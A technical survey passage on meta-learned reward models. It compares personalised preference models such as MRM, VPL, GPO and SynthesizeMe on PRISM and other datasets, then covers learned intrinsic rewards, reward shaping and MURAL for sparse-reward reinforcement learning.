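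Cai and colleagues compared MRM with a non-personalised Bradley–Terry model and several personalised ones. Three of these, GPO, VPL and SynthesizeMe, feed a person's past choices into the model as input instead of fitting weights. The figures are the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over people and then over 20 random splits:

| Method | PRISM, source users | PRISM, new users | Reddit, new workers (100 per source worker) | Reddit, new workers (150 per source worker) |
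|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1, no further training | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Skywork V2, no further training | 60.5 | 60.1 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, not personalised | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| PAL | 61.7 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, prompting only | 63.9 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
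| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| MRM on Skywork V1 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM on Skywork V2 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

MRM's best score for new PRISM users is 65.2%, one point above the Bradley–Terry model's 64.2%. But that score relies on Skywork V2, a newer base model, while most of the baselines use embeddings from V1. On V1, MRM scores 64.9%, so the gain with the same base model is 0.7 points. The published improvement of "around 1.5%" is a relative figure, measured against the best baseline in each column. Cai and colleagues mark only the V2 results as significantly better than the best baseline. On Reddit TLDR, where new workers supply far more labels, MRM's gain over Bradley–Terry with the same base model is larger, at 1.2 to 1.3 points.

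They also removed parts of MRM one at a time. For new PRISM users, the results were:

| Version of MRM on Skywork V1 | All new users | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network in place of the weighted sum | 63.8% | 37.2% |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |

Meta-learning therefore adds 1.8 points. However, the version without it, which fits each person's weights separately, much as LoRe does, scores 1.1 points below the model that does not personalise at all. So on PRISM, most of the benefit of meta-learning comes from undoing the damage caused by fitting weights to too few labels.

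### How far the results agree

LoRe originally looked much better. Bose and colleagues reported that it predicted 71.0% of new PRISM users' choices, ten points more than Bradley–Terry. Two later groups ran the same methods again. One was Cai and colleagues, and the other was Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The accuracy for new PRISM users was:

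| | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee, Kweon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| The group's own new method | LoRe | 64.9% (MRM on V1) | 61.6% |

Neither later group found any advantage for LoRe over Bradley–Terry. Lee, Kweon and colleagues used a different base model, a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters that they fine-tuned, but Cai and colleagues followed LoRe's design closely. Each group's method also came first in its own comparison. A gain of about one point over a well-trained shared model looks more credible than a gain of ten points.

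Lee, Kweon and colleagues represent each person by a range of plausible positions instead of a single set of weights. Their method was 1.4 points more accurate than Bradley–Terry on new PRISM users. Its probabilities were also more reliable, with the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points across source and new users. When labels are scarce, this reliability may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, because the system can fall back on the shared reward when its predictions for a person are uncertain.

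A larger base model doesn't seem to help on PRISM. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a fine-tuned reward model scored 63.3% with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion. On a personalised version of the Chatbot Arena dataset, the same increase in size raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.1%. This suggests that the PRISM labels limit accuracy more than model size does.

Gains are much larger for simulated users who are designed to have different tastes. On PersonalLLM, a dataset that uses mixtures of ten reward models in place of people, Bose and colleagues reported 93.3% for LoRe and 86.4% for Bradley–Terry with the most diverse users. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues re-ran the comparison, their own method scored 95.1% and Bradley–Terry 90.5%, but LoRe fell behind Bradley–Terry here too. Personal weights can evidently work when tastes differ strongly and the labels are clean.

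Predicting past choices is also only a stand-in for pleasing users, and Cai and colleagues did not test whether MRM leads to better responses. *PRISM-X* tested this for a related method. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned, and each chatted with four language models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from all participants' pooled preferences. Another also used a personal profile for each participant, built as a weighted mix of shared components. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than a generic model and the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the generic one, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from the pooled data.

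### The people the model serves worst

Complete MRM predicts only 37.9% of choices for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Part of this is sampling error, because with small test sets some people score badly by chance and end up in the worst tenth. Label noise and true disagreement are the other likely explanations, and they affect the score differently.

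*PRISM-X* gives a rough estimate of the noise in people's answers. Participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and their two answers agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.57, which means they agreed on about 79% of pairs, ignoring ties. If both kinds of answer are equally reliable and their errors are independent, each is wrong on about 12% of pairs, so a model that captured a person's taste perfectly would score about 88%.

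The original PRISM labels may be noisier because many of the choices were close. *PEARL* (2026), which uses PRISM for a different kind of personalisation, keeps only turns with four candidate responses whose ratings span more than 30% of the scale. This filter leaves 18.5% of the turns, though most of the others drop out because they had only two candidates. Cai and colleagues kept all the available data from the users they selected.

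But noise alone can't explain an expected score below 50%, because wrong labels only move scores towards 50%. If a model is right about 80% of a person's true preferences, label errors of 12% reduce its measured accuracy to 73%. If it is right about only 40%, the same errors raise the figure to 42%. Apart from bad luck, a score below 50% means that the model is wrong about most of the person's true preferences. A few labels and one small step may not be enough to reverse a shared preference for, for example, long and friendly answers.

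MRM's reweighting gives more weight to people with high loss, whether the cause is unusual tastes or careless answers. The extra weight should make the shared functions more useful to people with unusual tastes, but it trains those functions on errors when the answers were careless. Reweighting raised the worst tenth's accuracy by only 0.7 points, so neither effect appears to be large.

Different data would help to separate the two causes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of responses that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit a particular user, so a model can't score well just by recognising the better-written answer. Leading reward models do poorly on it. To measure the noise directly, researchers could ask each person to judge some of the comparisons twice.

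## Inferring a new reward function from examples without gradient steps

Few-shot preference learning and MRM adapt by running an optimiser on the new labels. A network can instead take the labelled examples as input and score new responses directly. Gradient descent trains this network beforehand, on adaptation and held-out sets from source users, but its weights stay fixed for new users. PEMIRL similarly uses one network to infer a task description from a recorded demonstration.

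### A learned user vector

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, summarises each user as a vector *z*:

1. A pre-trained language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding.
2. An encoder combines the two embeddings in each comparison, then merges all of a user's comparisons into a Gaussian distribution over *z*.
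3. The reward model takes a new response's embedding and a *z* drawn from that distribution, and outputs a reward.

Writing *q*(*z*|*A*) for the distribution that the encoder produces from the adaptation set *A*, and *p*(*z*) for a fixed or learned prior, the training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|A)}\left[-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected} \mid z)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|A)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

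The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second penalises encoder outputs that are far from the prior, which discourages confident inferences from a few answers. But in their largest language-model tests, Poddar and colleagues set β to zero, so nothing in the loss made the spread of *z* reflect how little data a user had supplied.

Those tests used simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot responses on several qualities. Each user judged responses on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. When there were two types of user and the data included only pairs on which they disagreed, VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of choices from eight comparisons, compared with 49.8% for a shared Bradley–Terry model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of the example labels were wrong. But the same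 types appeared in training and testing, so the encoder only had to identify each user's type. The comparisons also came from a small fixed pool, with each user labelling some of them.

VPL can also train a single policy that takes *z* as input and serves many users. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards varied greatly with *z*, which made this training harder. They replaced each state's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the dataset. This average always lies between 0 and 1, and using it as the reward raised the success rate in a maze task.

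### When the vector carries no information

The reward model can learn to ignore *z*. Differences between users' distributions then don't affect its predictions, and the encoder can reduce its penalty to zero by giving every user the same distribution. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure, called posterior collapse, in VPL. With four types of user, no component of *z* varied meaningfully between users at any of the three values of β they tried. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, VPL's accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for the shared model. The failure resembles memorisation in MAML, where the network stops using the adaptation set.

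Kim and Kim detect collapse by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every comparison, which simulates a user with opposite tastes. If the encoder's output barely changes, the encoder is making little use of the labels. In a working encoder, the mean of *z* reverses sign and the variance stays the same. Their method adds a loss that encourages this pattern and also changes the encoder and the reward model. The method raised accuracy to 62.2% with four types of user, but only from 62.7% to 63.7% with two.

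The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable. On pairs where two equally common types always disagree, no shared model can beat 50%, but Kim and Kim's shared model scored 62.6% with two types. Their data therefore probably include many pairs on which the types agree, which leaves less room for personalisation to improve on the shared model.

### A transformer over earlier answers

*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict a group's opinions from examples without a summary vector. Each example is a single input that joins the embedding of a question and answer to the group's score for that answer. For new answers, whose scores the transformer must predict, the input has a zero in place of the score. The transformer receives no information about the order of the examples, so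 shuffling them does not change its predictions. The number of examples varies at random during training, which prepares the transformer for both small and large adaptation sets.

The tests used opinion surveys, where the score was the share of a group that chose each answer. GPO saw 15 or 20 questions per group and predicted the rest. Its agreement with the true answers was 7.1% higher than the next-best method's for US demographic groups and 8.4% higher for countries. On the US data, the next-best method was a language model fine-tuned to use examples in its prompt, and it took about 4.7 times as long to train. Separate reward models trained for each group on the same few examples did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues suspect they overfit. GPO also did best at predicting individuals' answers from 12 of their other answers.

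Adding a written description of each group to the input made GPO less accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPO's small transformer, unlike a large language model, has too little general knowledge to use the description.

A survey share is also much more informative than a comparison, because it combines many people's answers and shows how strongly the group leans. Zhao and colleagues describe a version of GPO for comparisons, but their experiments use survey data. When Cai and colleagues applied GPO to the comparisons in PRISM, it performed only as well as the shared model on new users.

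### Written personas and few-shot prompts

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector with text. A language model first guesses which response the user preferred in past comparisons and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses, repeats this for ten random subsets of the comparisons, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's remaining choices. The language model then turns these explanations into a short description of the user. Finally, the method runs ten more trials to select the most useful comparisons to include with this description.

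The resulting prompt works with a model available only through an online service, and users can read and correct it. Ryan and colleagues tested it on 89 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using pairs of responses on which AI judges disagreed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53.7% without personalisation to 61.6%. GPO scored 56.7% and VPL 54.9% with the same model, though the margins of error were four to six points.

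The selected comparisons may be more useful than the persona. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the comparisons alone reached 62.0%, and adding the persona did not change this. The persona alone scored 53.7%, three points below the same model with no information about the user.

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), by Singh and colleagues (2025), also puts comparisons in the prompt, but it trains the language model itself to use them. Ryan and colleagues describe it as a meta-learning algorithm with a persona-generation step, and note that training on synthetic users helped it adapt to real ones. Preference optimisation trains the policy directly, by making preferred responses more likely relative to a reference copy of the model. The policy π then contains an implicit reward:

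$$r(x,y \mid A) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, A)}$$

Here β is a scaling constant, unrelated to the one in VPL. FSPO can therefore write a personalised response immediately. VPL, GPO and SynthesizeMe produce scores, which a system must then use to choose among candidate responses or to train a policy.

### Steering internal activations

The method in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) runs a frozen language model on each labelled example and records the output of every attention head, a component that moves information between words. It then averages these outputs over the examples. To judge a new response, it replaces the outputs of selected heads with these averages, asks the model whether the response meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

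Choosing the heads takes 600 optimisation steps, which sample random subsets and gradually favour heads that improve the model's judgements on labelled examples. The model's weights never change, but each new criterion requires its own search for heads.

On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs for testing reward models, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% without examples, 76.1% with 12 and 77.2% with 130. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on the same 130 examples gave 73.6%. The gains were larger when the examples taught the model to avoid a specific mistake. When the wrong answer in each pair was deliberately longer, the model chose correctly 1.4% of the time without examples and 78.4% with 80 examples. A second model reached only 49.2%.

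These experiments adapt the model to a criterion rather than to a person. The paper suggests that the method works best when a few examples define the criterion well, as with safety, and less well for a broad subject such as mathematics. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

### A claimed limit on learning from comparisons

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that networks of this kind can't fully adapt to a new person from comparisons alone. They call this "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data", but their theorem supports a narrower conclusion.

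In their set-up, a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. For each comparison, δ is the second response's features minus the first's, and the label *y* is +1 if the person chose the second response and −1 otherwise. A simplified transformer layer, called linear attention, predicts the probability that the person will choose the second response in a new pair δ_new as

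$$P = \sigma\left(\hat\mu^{\top} U\, \delta_{\text{new}}\right), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j \delta_j$$

The vector μ̂ is the winner's features minus the loser's, averaged over *M* comparisons. The matrix *U* is learned from source users and then fixed, so the layer always estimates the person's weights as *U*ᵀμ̂.

This has the same form as one step of gradient descent. Starting from zero weights, a step of size α on the average Bradley–Terry loss moves the weights to (α/2)μ̂. The matrix *U* therefore acts like a set of learned step sizes.

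As comparisons accumulate, μ̂ approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^{\top}\delta\right)\delta\right]$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so doubling a strong preference hardly changes the average. Sun and colleagues prove that, for some populations and distributions of comparisons, the predicted probabilities stay wrong for some users no matter how many comparisons those users supply.

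Their proof uses a single feature, with δ equal to +1 or −1. The average is tanh(θ/2), so a correct prediction requires *U* tanh(θ/2) = θ. *U* must therefore be 2.2 for a user with θ = 1 and 4.1 for one with θ = 4, so no single value suits both. The best value for the population in the proof is about 2.6, after correcting a factor-of-two error that does not affect the conclusion. With this value, the layer predicts a choice probability of 0.92 for the user with θ = 4, but the true probability is 0.98.

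With one feature, only the layer's confidence is wrong, but with two it can also predict the wrong choice. Suppose a chatbot user has a weight of 4 for thoroughness and 1 for plain language. In half the comparisons the answers differ only in thoroughness, by one point, and in the other half only in plain language, also by one point. The average signed features approach 0.48 and 0.23, a ratio of about two to one instead of four to one. If *U* treats both features alike, the layer will predict that the user rejects an answer that is one point more thorough and three points less plain than the alternative, although the user would choose it 73% of the time.

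### Why the limit lies in the decoder

The comparisons in this example are enough to find the weights. The user chooses the more thorough answer 98.2% of the time and the plainer one 73.1% of the time. Taking log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) of these frequencies gives 4 and 1.

The same holds in general. The average μ(θ) is the gradient of the function

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[2\log\cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^{\top}\delta\right)\right]$$

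Like the Bradley–Terry loss for personal weights, *F* is convex. When the feature differences span the whole space, the second derivatives of *F* are positive in every direction, so *F* is strictly convex. The gradient of a strictly convex function is different at every point, so different sets of weights always produce different averages. Logistic regression fits the weights to the data instead of applying a fixed matrix, so it converges on the true weights as comparisons accumulate.

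Sun and colleagues assume this spanning condition in their analysis of training. They also argue that comparisons show only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. But in the Bradley–Terry model, which they use, people choose less consistently when two options have similar rewards, so the frequency of each choice shows how strong the preference is.

The theorem therefore applies to one linear layer with a fixed decoder, not to comparisons or transformers in general. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers carry out gradient descent internally, and enough gradient steps on the Bradley–Terry loss would amount to logistic regression.

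### Adding response times

Sun and colleagues propose measuring how long people take to choose. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate *u* = θᵀδ, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. Strong preferences lead to faster decisions. The expected label and response time *t* are

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \tanh\left(\tfrac{u}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(u/2)}{2u}$$

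Dividing the first by the second cancels the tanh and leaves 2*u*, which is linear in the weights. A fixed matrix can decode this signal correctly.

The experiments used a linear-attention layer and GPT-2, a small language model. In the synthetic test, familiar users came from the two clusters used in training and new users from a third. The other test used 42 people's choices between pairs of foods, with some participants kept out of training as new users. The figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly:

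| | Choices only, familiar users | Choices only, new users | With response times, familiar users | With response times, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear attention | 93.6 | 78.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Synthetic, GPT-2 | 92.5 | 69.4 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Food, GPT-2, 4 examples | 60.6 | 58.1 | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| Food, GPT-2, 8 examples | 67.9 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| Food, GPT-2, 16 examples | 67.5 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 70.5 |

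Response times clearly helped with new users but lowered accuracy for familiar users in the synthetic tests. The results do not show that choices alone are insufficient. The theorem does not cover GPT-2, which has many layers, and its 23-point drop may reflect training on only two clusters of users. A logistic regression on the same examples would have separated these explanations, but the comparison does not include one. In the food test, the features came from each participant's own ratings of the foods, so the model had information about a new person's tastes before receiving any choices.

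The remedy is also hard to apply to one person. The cancellation works for average labels and average times, so Sun and colleagues average the answers of *K* people who share the same reward. Their bound on the squared error, with *N* examples per source user, is of order

$$\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}$$

With one answer per question, *K* is 1 and the bound does not shrink to zero however many questions the person answers. With many answers to the same question, the share choosing each response shows how strong the preference is, even without response times. Response times could still help get more information from a limited number of answers, but for chatbot responses they would also include reading time.

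### Costs and behaviour as examples accumulate

The methods move different amounts of work from the new user to the training phase:

| Method | Trained beforehand | Examples in the tests | Work for each new user or criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Encoder and reward model | Up to 8 comparisons | One pass through the encoder |
| GPO | Small transformer | 12–20 survey questions | Computing embeddings, then one pass |
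| SynthesizeMe | Instructions for writing personas | About 5–15 comparisons | 20 trials, each with several model calls |
| FSPO | The language model | A few comparisons | A longer prompt |
| Activation Reward Models | Nothing beyond the base model | 12–130 labelled examples | 600 steps to choose heads |

A single pass takes much less computation than fine-tuning a language model for each person. Zhao and colleagues ran their per-person fine-tuning baselines on only one of 15 surveys because of the computation required. A single pass saves little over fitting a few personal weights, because logistic regression on stored features also takes very little computation.

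Long examples are a greater problem for methods that keep text in the prompt. If each comparison contains two 300-word responses, ten comparisons add 6,000 words to every request, although a system can cache some of the processing. GPO reduces each example to one input, VPL reduces the whole set to one vector, and activation steering adds nothing to the prompt. This compression can lose information that matters for a particular person.

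A network's training on source users should matter less as labels accumulate. Logistic regression keeps approaching the best weights for its features, whereas a fixed network's training and design limit how far it can improve. Linear attention converges to a biased answer, and activation steering gained only 1.2 points when the number of examples rose from 12 to 130. GPO was trained with 10 to 100 examples at a time, so its performance with several hundred would depend on how well it generalises beyond that range.

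## Learned rewards when the environment reports only success or failure

Some target tasks come with no demonstrations or comparisons, only an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded. Engineers can use that check as the reward, but *RF-Agent* (2026) notes that such sparse measures make a policy hard to train. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the same problem in language models trained on questions with known answers. A common training method samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

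A dense stand-in reward, which scores every step, would let the agent start learning before its first success. Meta-learning can produce such a reward if external reward is easy to obtain on some source tasks.

### A reward trained for its effect on learning

An intrinsic reward is a signal that helps an agent learn but does not define its task. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, learn one by looking at an agent's whole lifetime, meaning all its training on one task, from a random policy to the last episode. Write η for the parameters of the intrinsic reward and θ*ₜ* for the policy's parameters after *t* updates. The problem has two levels:

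$$\max_\eta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{ext}}_t\right] \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta_t)$$

The inner loop, on the right, trains the policy to increase *J*_η, its intrinsic return in one episode. The outer loop, on the left, changes η to increase the external reward over the whole lifetime, averaged over source tasks and random starting policies. Unlike MAML's outer loop, which learns the policy's initial weights, this one learns the intrinsic reward, and the policy starts from random weights.

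Optimising return over the agent's whole lifetime matters when the agent has to give up some reward to learn. Trying an unfamiliar object may lower its score in one episode but raise it in the next hundred. When Zheng and colleagues optimised the return of single episodes instead, the learned rewards were worse in three of their four test worlds.

### Differentiating through training, or treating it as a black box

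Suppose an agent can push a door or wait, starts with a 50% chance of each, and succeeds only if it pushes. The intrinsic reward is η for pushing and 0 for waiting. If the policy has one parameter θ and pushes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), one update with step size 1 moves θ from 0 to 0.25η. With η = 1, the chance of pushing rises to 56%.

Zheng and colleagues improve η by differentiating through this update:

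$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[G\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;\nabla_\eta\theta\right]$$

Here *G* is the external return over the rest of the lifetime, and the last factor is the effect of the intrinsic reward on the policy's parameters. In the example that factor is 0.25, which the program can compute from the update rule. It needs external trials only to learn that pushing succeeds. However, a lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues differentiate through a fixed number of updates and train another network to predict the external return from the rest of the lifetime.

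*Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments* (Pappalardo, Ramele and Santos, 2024) treats the reward function as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives out, and trains it by ordinary reinforcement learning to increase the external return. This avoids differentiating through the inner loop. The reward function draws each reward from a Gaussian distribution, and the outer loop makes a draw more likely if high external return followed it.

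In the door example, the outer loop might try η = 0.5 and η = 1.5, which lead to success rates of 53% and 59%. It would need about 500 trials of each for the gap to be twice its standard error. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that gradients through the inner loop can give a less noisy signal, but the black-box approach needs no second derivatives and works with any inner training algorithm. They did not compare the two approaches on the same tasks.

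### What the learned rewards captured

Zheng and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds. The reward network is recurrent, so each reward can depend on the agent's whole lifetime so far, including past external rewards.

| World | What the agent faces | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | A hidden goal that stays in place for 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
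| Random ABC | Three objects with values that differ between lifetimes, though B is never good | Trying A and C in turn, then repeating the better one |
| Key-Box | The same objects in boxes, plus a key that has no value but opens them | Fetching the key before going to a box |
| Non-stationary ABC | The values of A and C swap every 250 episodes | Committing less to the current favourite shortly before a swap |

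In Key-Box, agents trained on the external reward never learned to open a box. After the agent found the goal in Empty Rooms, a standard exploration bonus for rarely visited places kept drawing it away, while the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration. Unlike the fixed scoring rules in the earlier sections, these learned rewards can give different amounts for the same move, depending on what the agent has already tried. Performance fell sharply when the network could use only the current step.

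When nothing else had changed, RL², a recurrent policy meta-trained on the same tasks, did better overall than agents trained on the learned reward. RL² performed well from the first episode, while those agents started from random behaviour and eventually came close to its performance.

The learned reward was more useful when the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down, and in another test added four diagonal moves. New agents still learned from the reward in both tests, while RL² and a MAML-trained policy did poorly with reversed controls. The reward also worked for agents that used a different learning algorithm. It carried over because it scores changes in the agent's state, whatever action caused them. Zheng and colleagues describe this as generalising to changed dynamics, but only the controls changed, not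 the goals or objects.

### Eight episodes on a robot arm

Pappalardo and colleagues tried learned rewards on Meta-World's simulated arm in three experiments, one each for reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. Meta-training used 50 positions of the goal or object, and testing used 50 new ones. The arm's observations did not include the goal position.

During meta-training, the outer loop used Meta-World's hand-written dense rewards to measure how well each lifetime went. The reward network's input included the success signal but not the dense rewards, so the network could work without them at test time. The success signal was between 0.3 and 1 for success, with higher values for faster success, and −0.2 at the end of a failed episode. On each test task, a new policy with random weights had 4,000 steps to learn from, which is eight episodes and two rounds of updates.

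Policies trained directly on the success signal made little or no progress. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded much more often, and did as well on new positions as on those used in meta-training. They also outperformed policies trained on the dense rewards, but this mainly shows that they learned faster, because 4,000 steps is very little practice and meta-training had optimised the learned reward for that length. Pappalardo and colleagues had also selected tasks on which the dense rewards led to some progress within that limit, and they repeated meta-training only three times per benchmark.

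The method failed on new kinds of task. Pappalardo and colleagues meta-trained it on ten kinds, including opening a door and closing a drawer, then tested it on five others, including closing a door and opening a drawer. The policies did slightly better than random behaviour but rarely succeeded. Scoring each action separately, instead of giving rewards that the policy adds up over time, helped a little on some benchmarks but did not fix the failure on new kinds of task.

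Meta-learned policies also perform poorly on this benchmark. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) reports that MAML reached a success rate of 21.0% on the ten kinds of task used for training and 13.2% on the five new ones. Hejna and Sadigh's reward model learned three of these five tasks, but it had hundreds or thousands of comparisons for each and far more practice. Eight failed episodes provide very little information about what an unfamiliar task requires.

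### Learning a shaping term

An intrinsic reward replaces the external reward, so a badly learned one can train a policy for the wrong goal. Meta-learned shaping keeps the external reward and adds a potential-based term, which leaves the best policy unchanged. *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2021) argues that the ideal potential for a state is its optimal value, the highest discounted return an agent can expect from that state.

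Take a corridor with a reward of 1 for entering the goal and γ = 0.9. The optimal values are 1 for the square next to the goal, 0.9 for the square before it and 0.81 for the one before that. From the middle square, the shaped rewards are:

- towards the goal: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- away from the goal: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17

With this potential, the best action in every state has an expected reward of 0, and no action has a higher one. The agent can therefore choose well by looking only at immediate rewards.

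Finding the optimal values would require solving most of the task first, so Zou and colleagues use MAML to train a network that estimates them after a little practice on a new task. If the target task has the same actions as the source tasks, the estimates keep adapting while the policy learns. If the actions differ, the estimates stay fixed and a new agent uses them while training from scratch. *HMRL* (2020) also meta-learns a potential, but its network takes information about the environment as an additional input, so similar states can have different potentials in different environments.

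Zou and colleagues meta-trained on 1,000 small mazes and tested on 40 new ones. The learned potential sped up training more than two common hand-written ones, based on the straight-line distance and the grid distance to the goal. Random potentials also leave the best policy unchanged, but with them the median return stayed at zero for the whole test. The guarantee that the best policy is unchanged therefore doesn't ensure that learning is fast enough to be useful.

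In the same experiments, shaping outperformed a version of Zheng and colleagues' intrinsic rewards, but the intrinsic rewards caught up after much more meta-training. Shaping also helped pole-balancing agents when their actions changed from a few fixed pushes to continuously variable force. Zou and colleagues do not expect shaping to work across fundamentally different tasks, such as a mix of pushing, sliding and pressing.

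### Turning examples of success into a reward

MURAL (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) needs no source tasks. A person supplies examples of states in which the task is complete, such as a door open at the right angle. These are easier to provide than demonstrations because they do not have to show how to reach those states. A classifier learns to distinguish the examples from states that the agent has visited, and its estimated probability of success serves as the reward.

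An ordinary classifier soon becomes too confident. Until the agent succeeds, every state it visits counts as a failure, so the classifier can give all of them a probability of success near zero, which leaves the agent without guidance. The usual remedies smooth the classifier's output, but this can mislead the agent. In a maze described in Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), places just across a wall from the goal get a high reward because they are close to it in a straight line, and the agent gets stuck there.

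MURAL instead measures how easily the classifier could accept either answer. For each state *s*, it considers two classifiers, one fitted to the data with *s* added as a success and one with *s* added as a failure. The reward is

$$r(s) = \frac{p_1(\text{success} \mid s)}{p_1(\text{success} \mid s) + p_0(\text{failure} \mid s)}$$

where *p*₁ comes from the classifier that counted *s* as a success and *p*₀ from the other. Suppose the classifier stores a separate estimate for each state, and the agent has visited *s* eight times without success. With one success added, the estimated chance of success is 1/9. With another failure added, the chance of failure is 1. The reward is therefore (1/9)/(1/9 + 1) = 0.1, and in general it is 1/(*N* + 2) after *N* visits. An unvisited state gets 0.5, so the agent has a reason to explore. A neural network also generalises between similar states, which gives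 higher rewards to unexplored places that resemble the success examples.

Li and colleagues needed 15 to 21 seconds to fit two classifiers for each state, and Robohub estimates that training one agent this way would take over a month. Meta-learning makes the method practical. Li and colleagues take states from the current data, label each one both ways, and treat each labelled state, together with the rest of the data, as a separate task for MAML. From the resulting starting point, a single gradient step approximates a full refit and takes about 0.009 seconds. MAML saves computation here but does not transfer knowledge from other tasks.

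Li and colleagues tested MURAL on two mazes and five simulated robot tasks, with 150 success examples for each. It matched or beat a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal, and learning was generally faster than with an ordinary success classifier. Taking one gradient step without meta-training worked much worse. The agents received exact positions and joint angles as input, so the experiments did not test how well the method works from camera images.

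### Where the external reward comes from

Learned intrinsic rewards and learned shaping need less external reward on the target task, but they use a great deal of it on the source tasks. In Pappalardo and colleagues' experiments, each outer update used 30 lifetimes of 6,000 steps, and meta-training continued until 200 updates had brought no clear improvement. Those last 200 updates alone took 36 million steps, compared with 4,000 for learning a target task. Meta-training used dense, hand-written rewards, and Pappalardo and colleagues list meta-training on success signals alone as a goal for future work.

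The source rewards can be sparse if agents can reach them by trial and error. Zou and colleagues' mazes and Empty Rooms both gave a reward only at the goal. But the source tasks must be varied enough to cover what the target task will require. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated environments are becoming easier to generate, but anticipating every objective an agent will face remains difficult.

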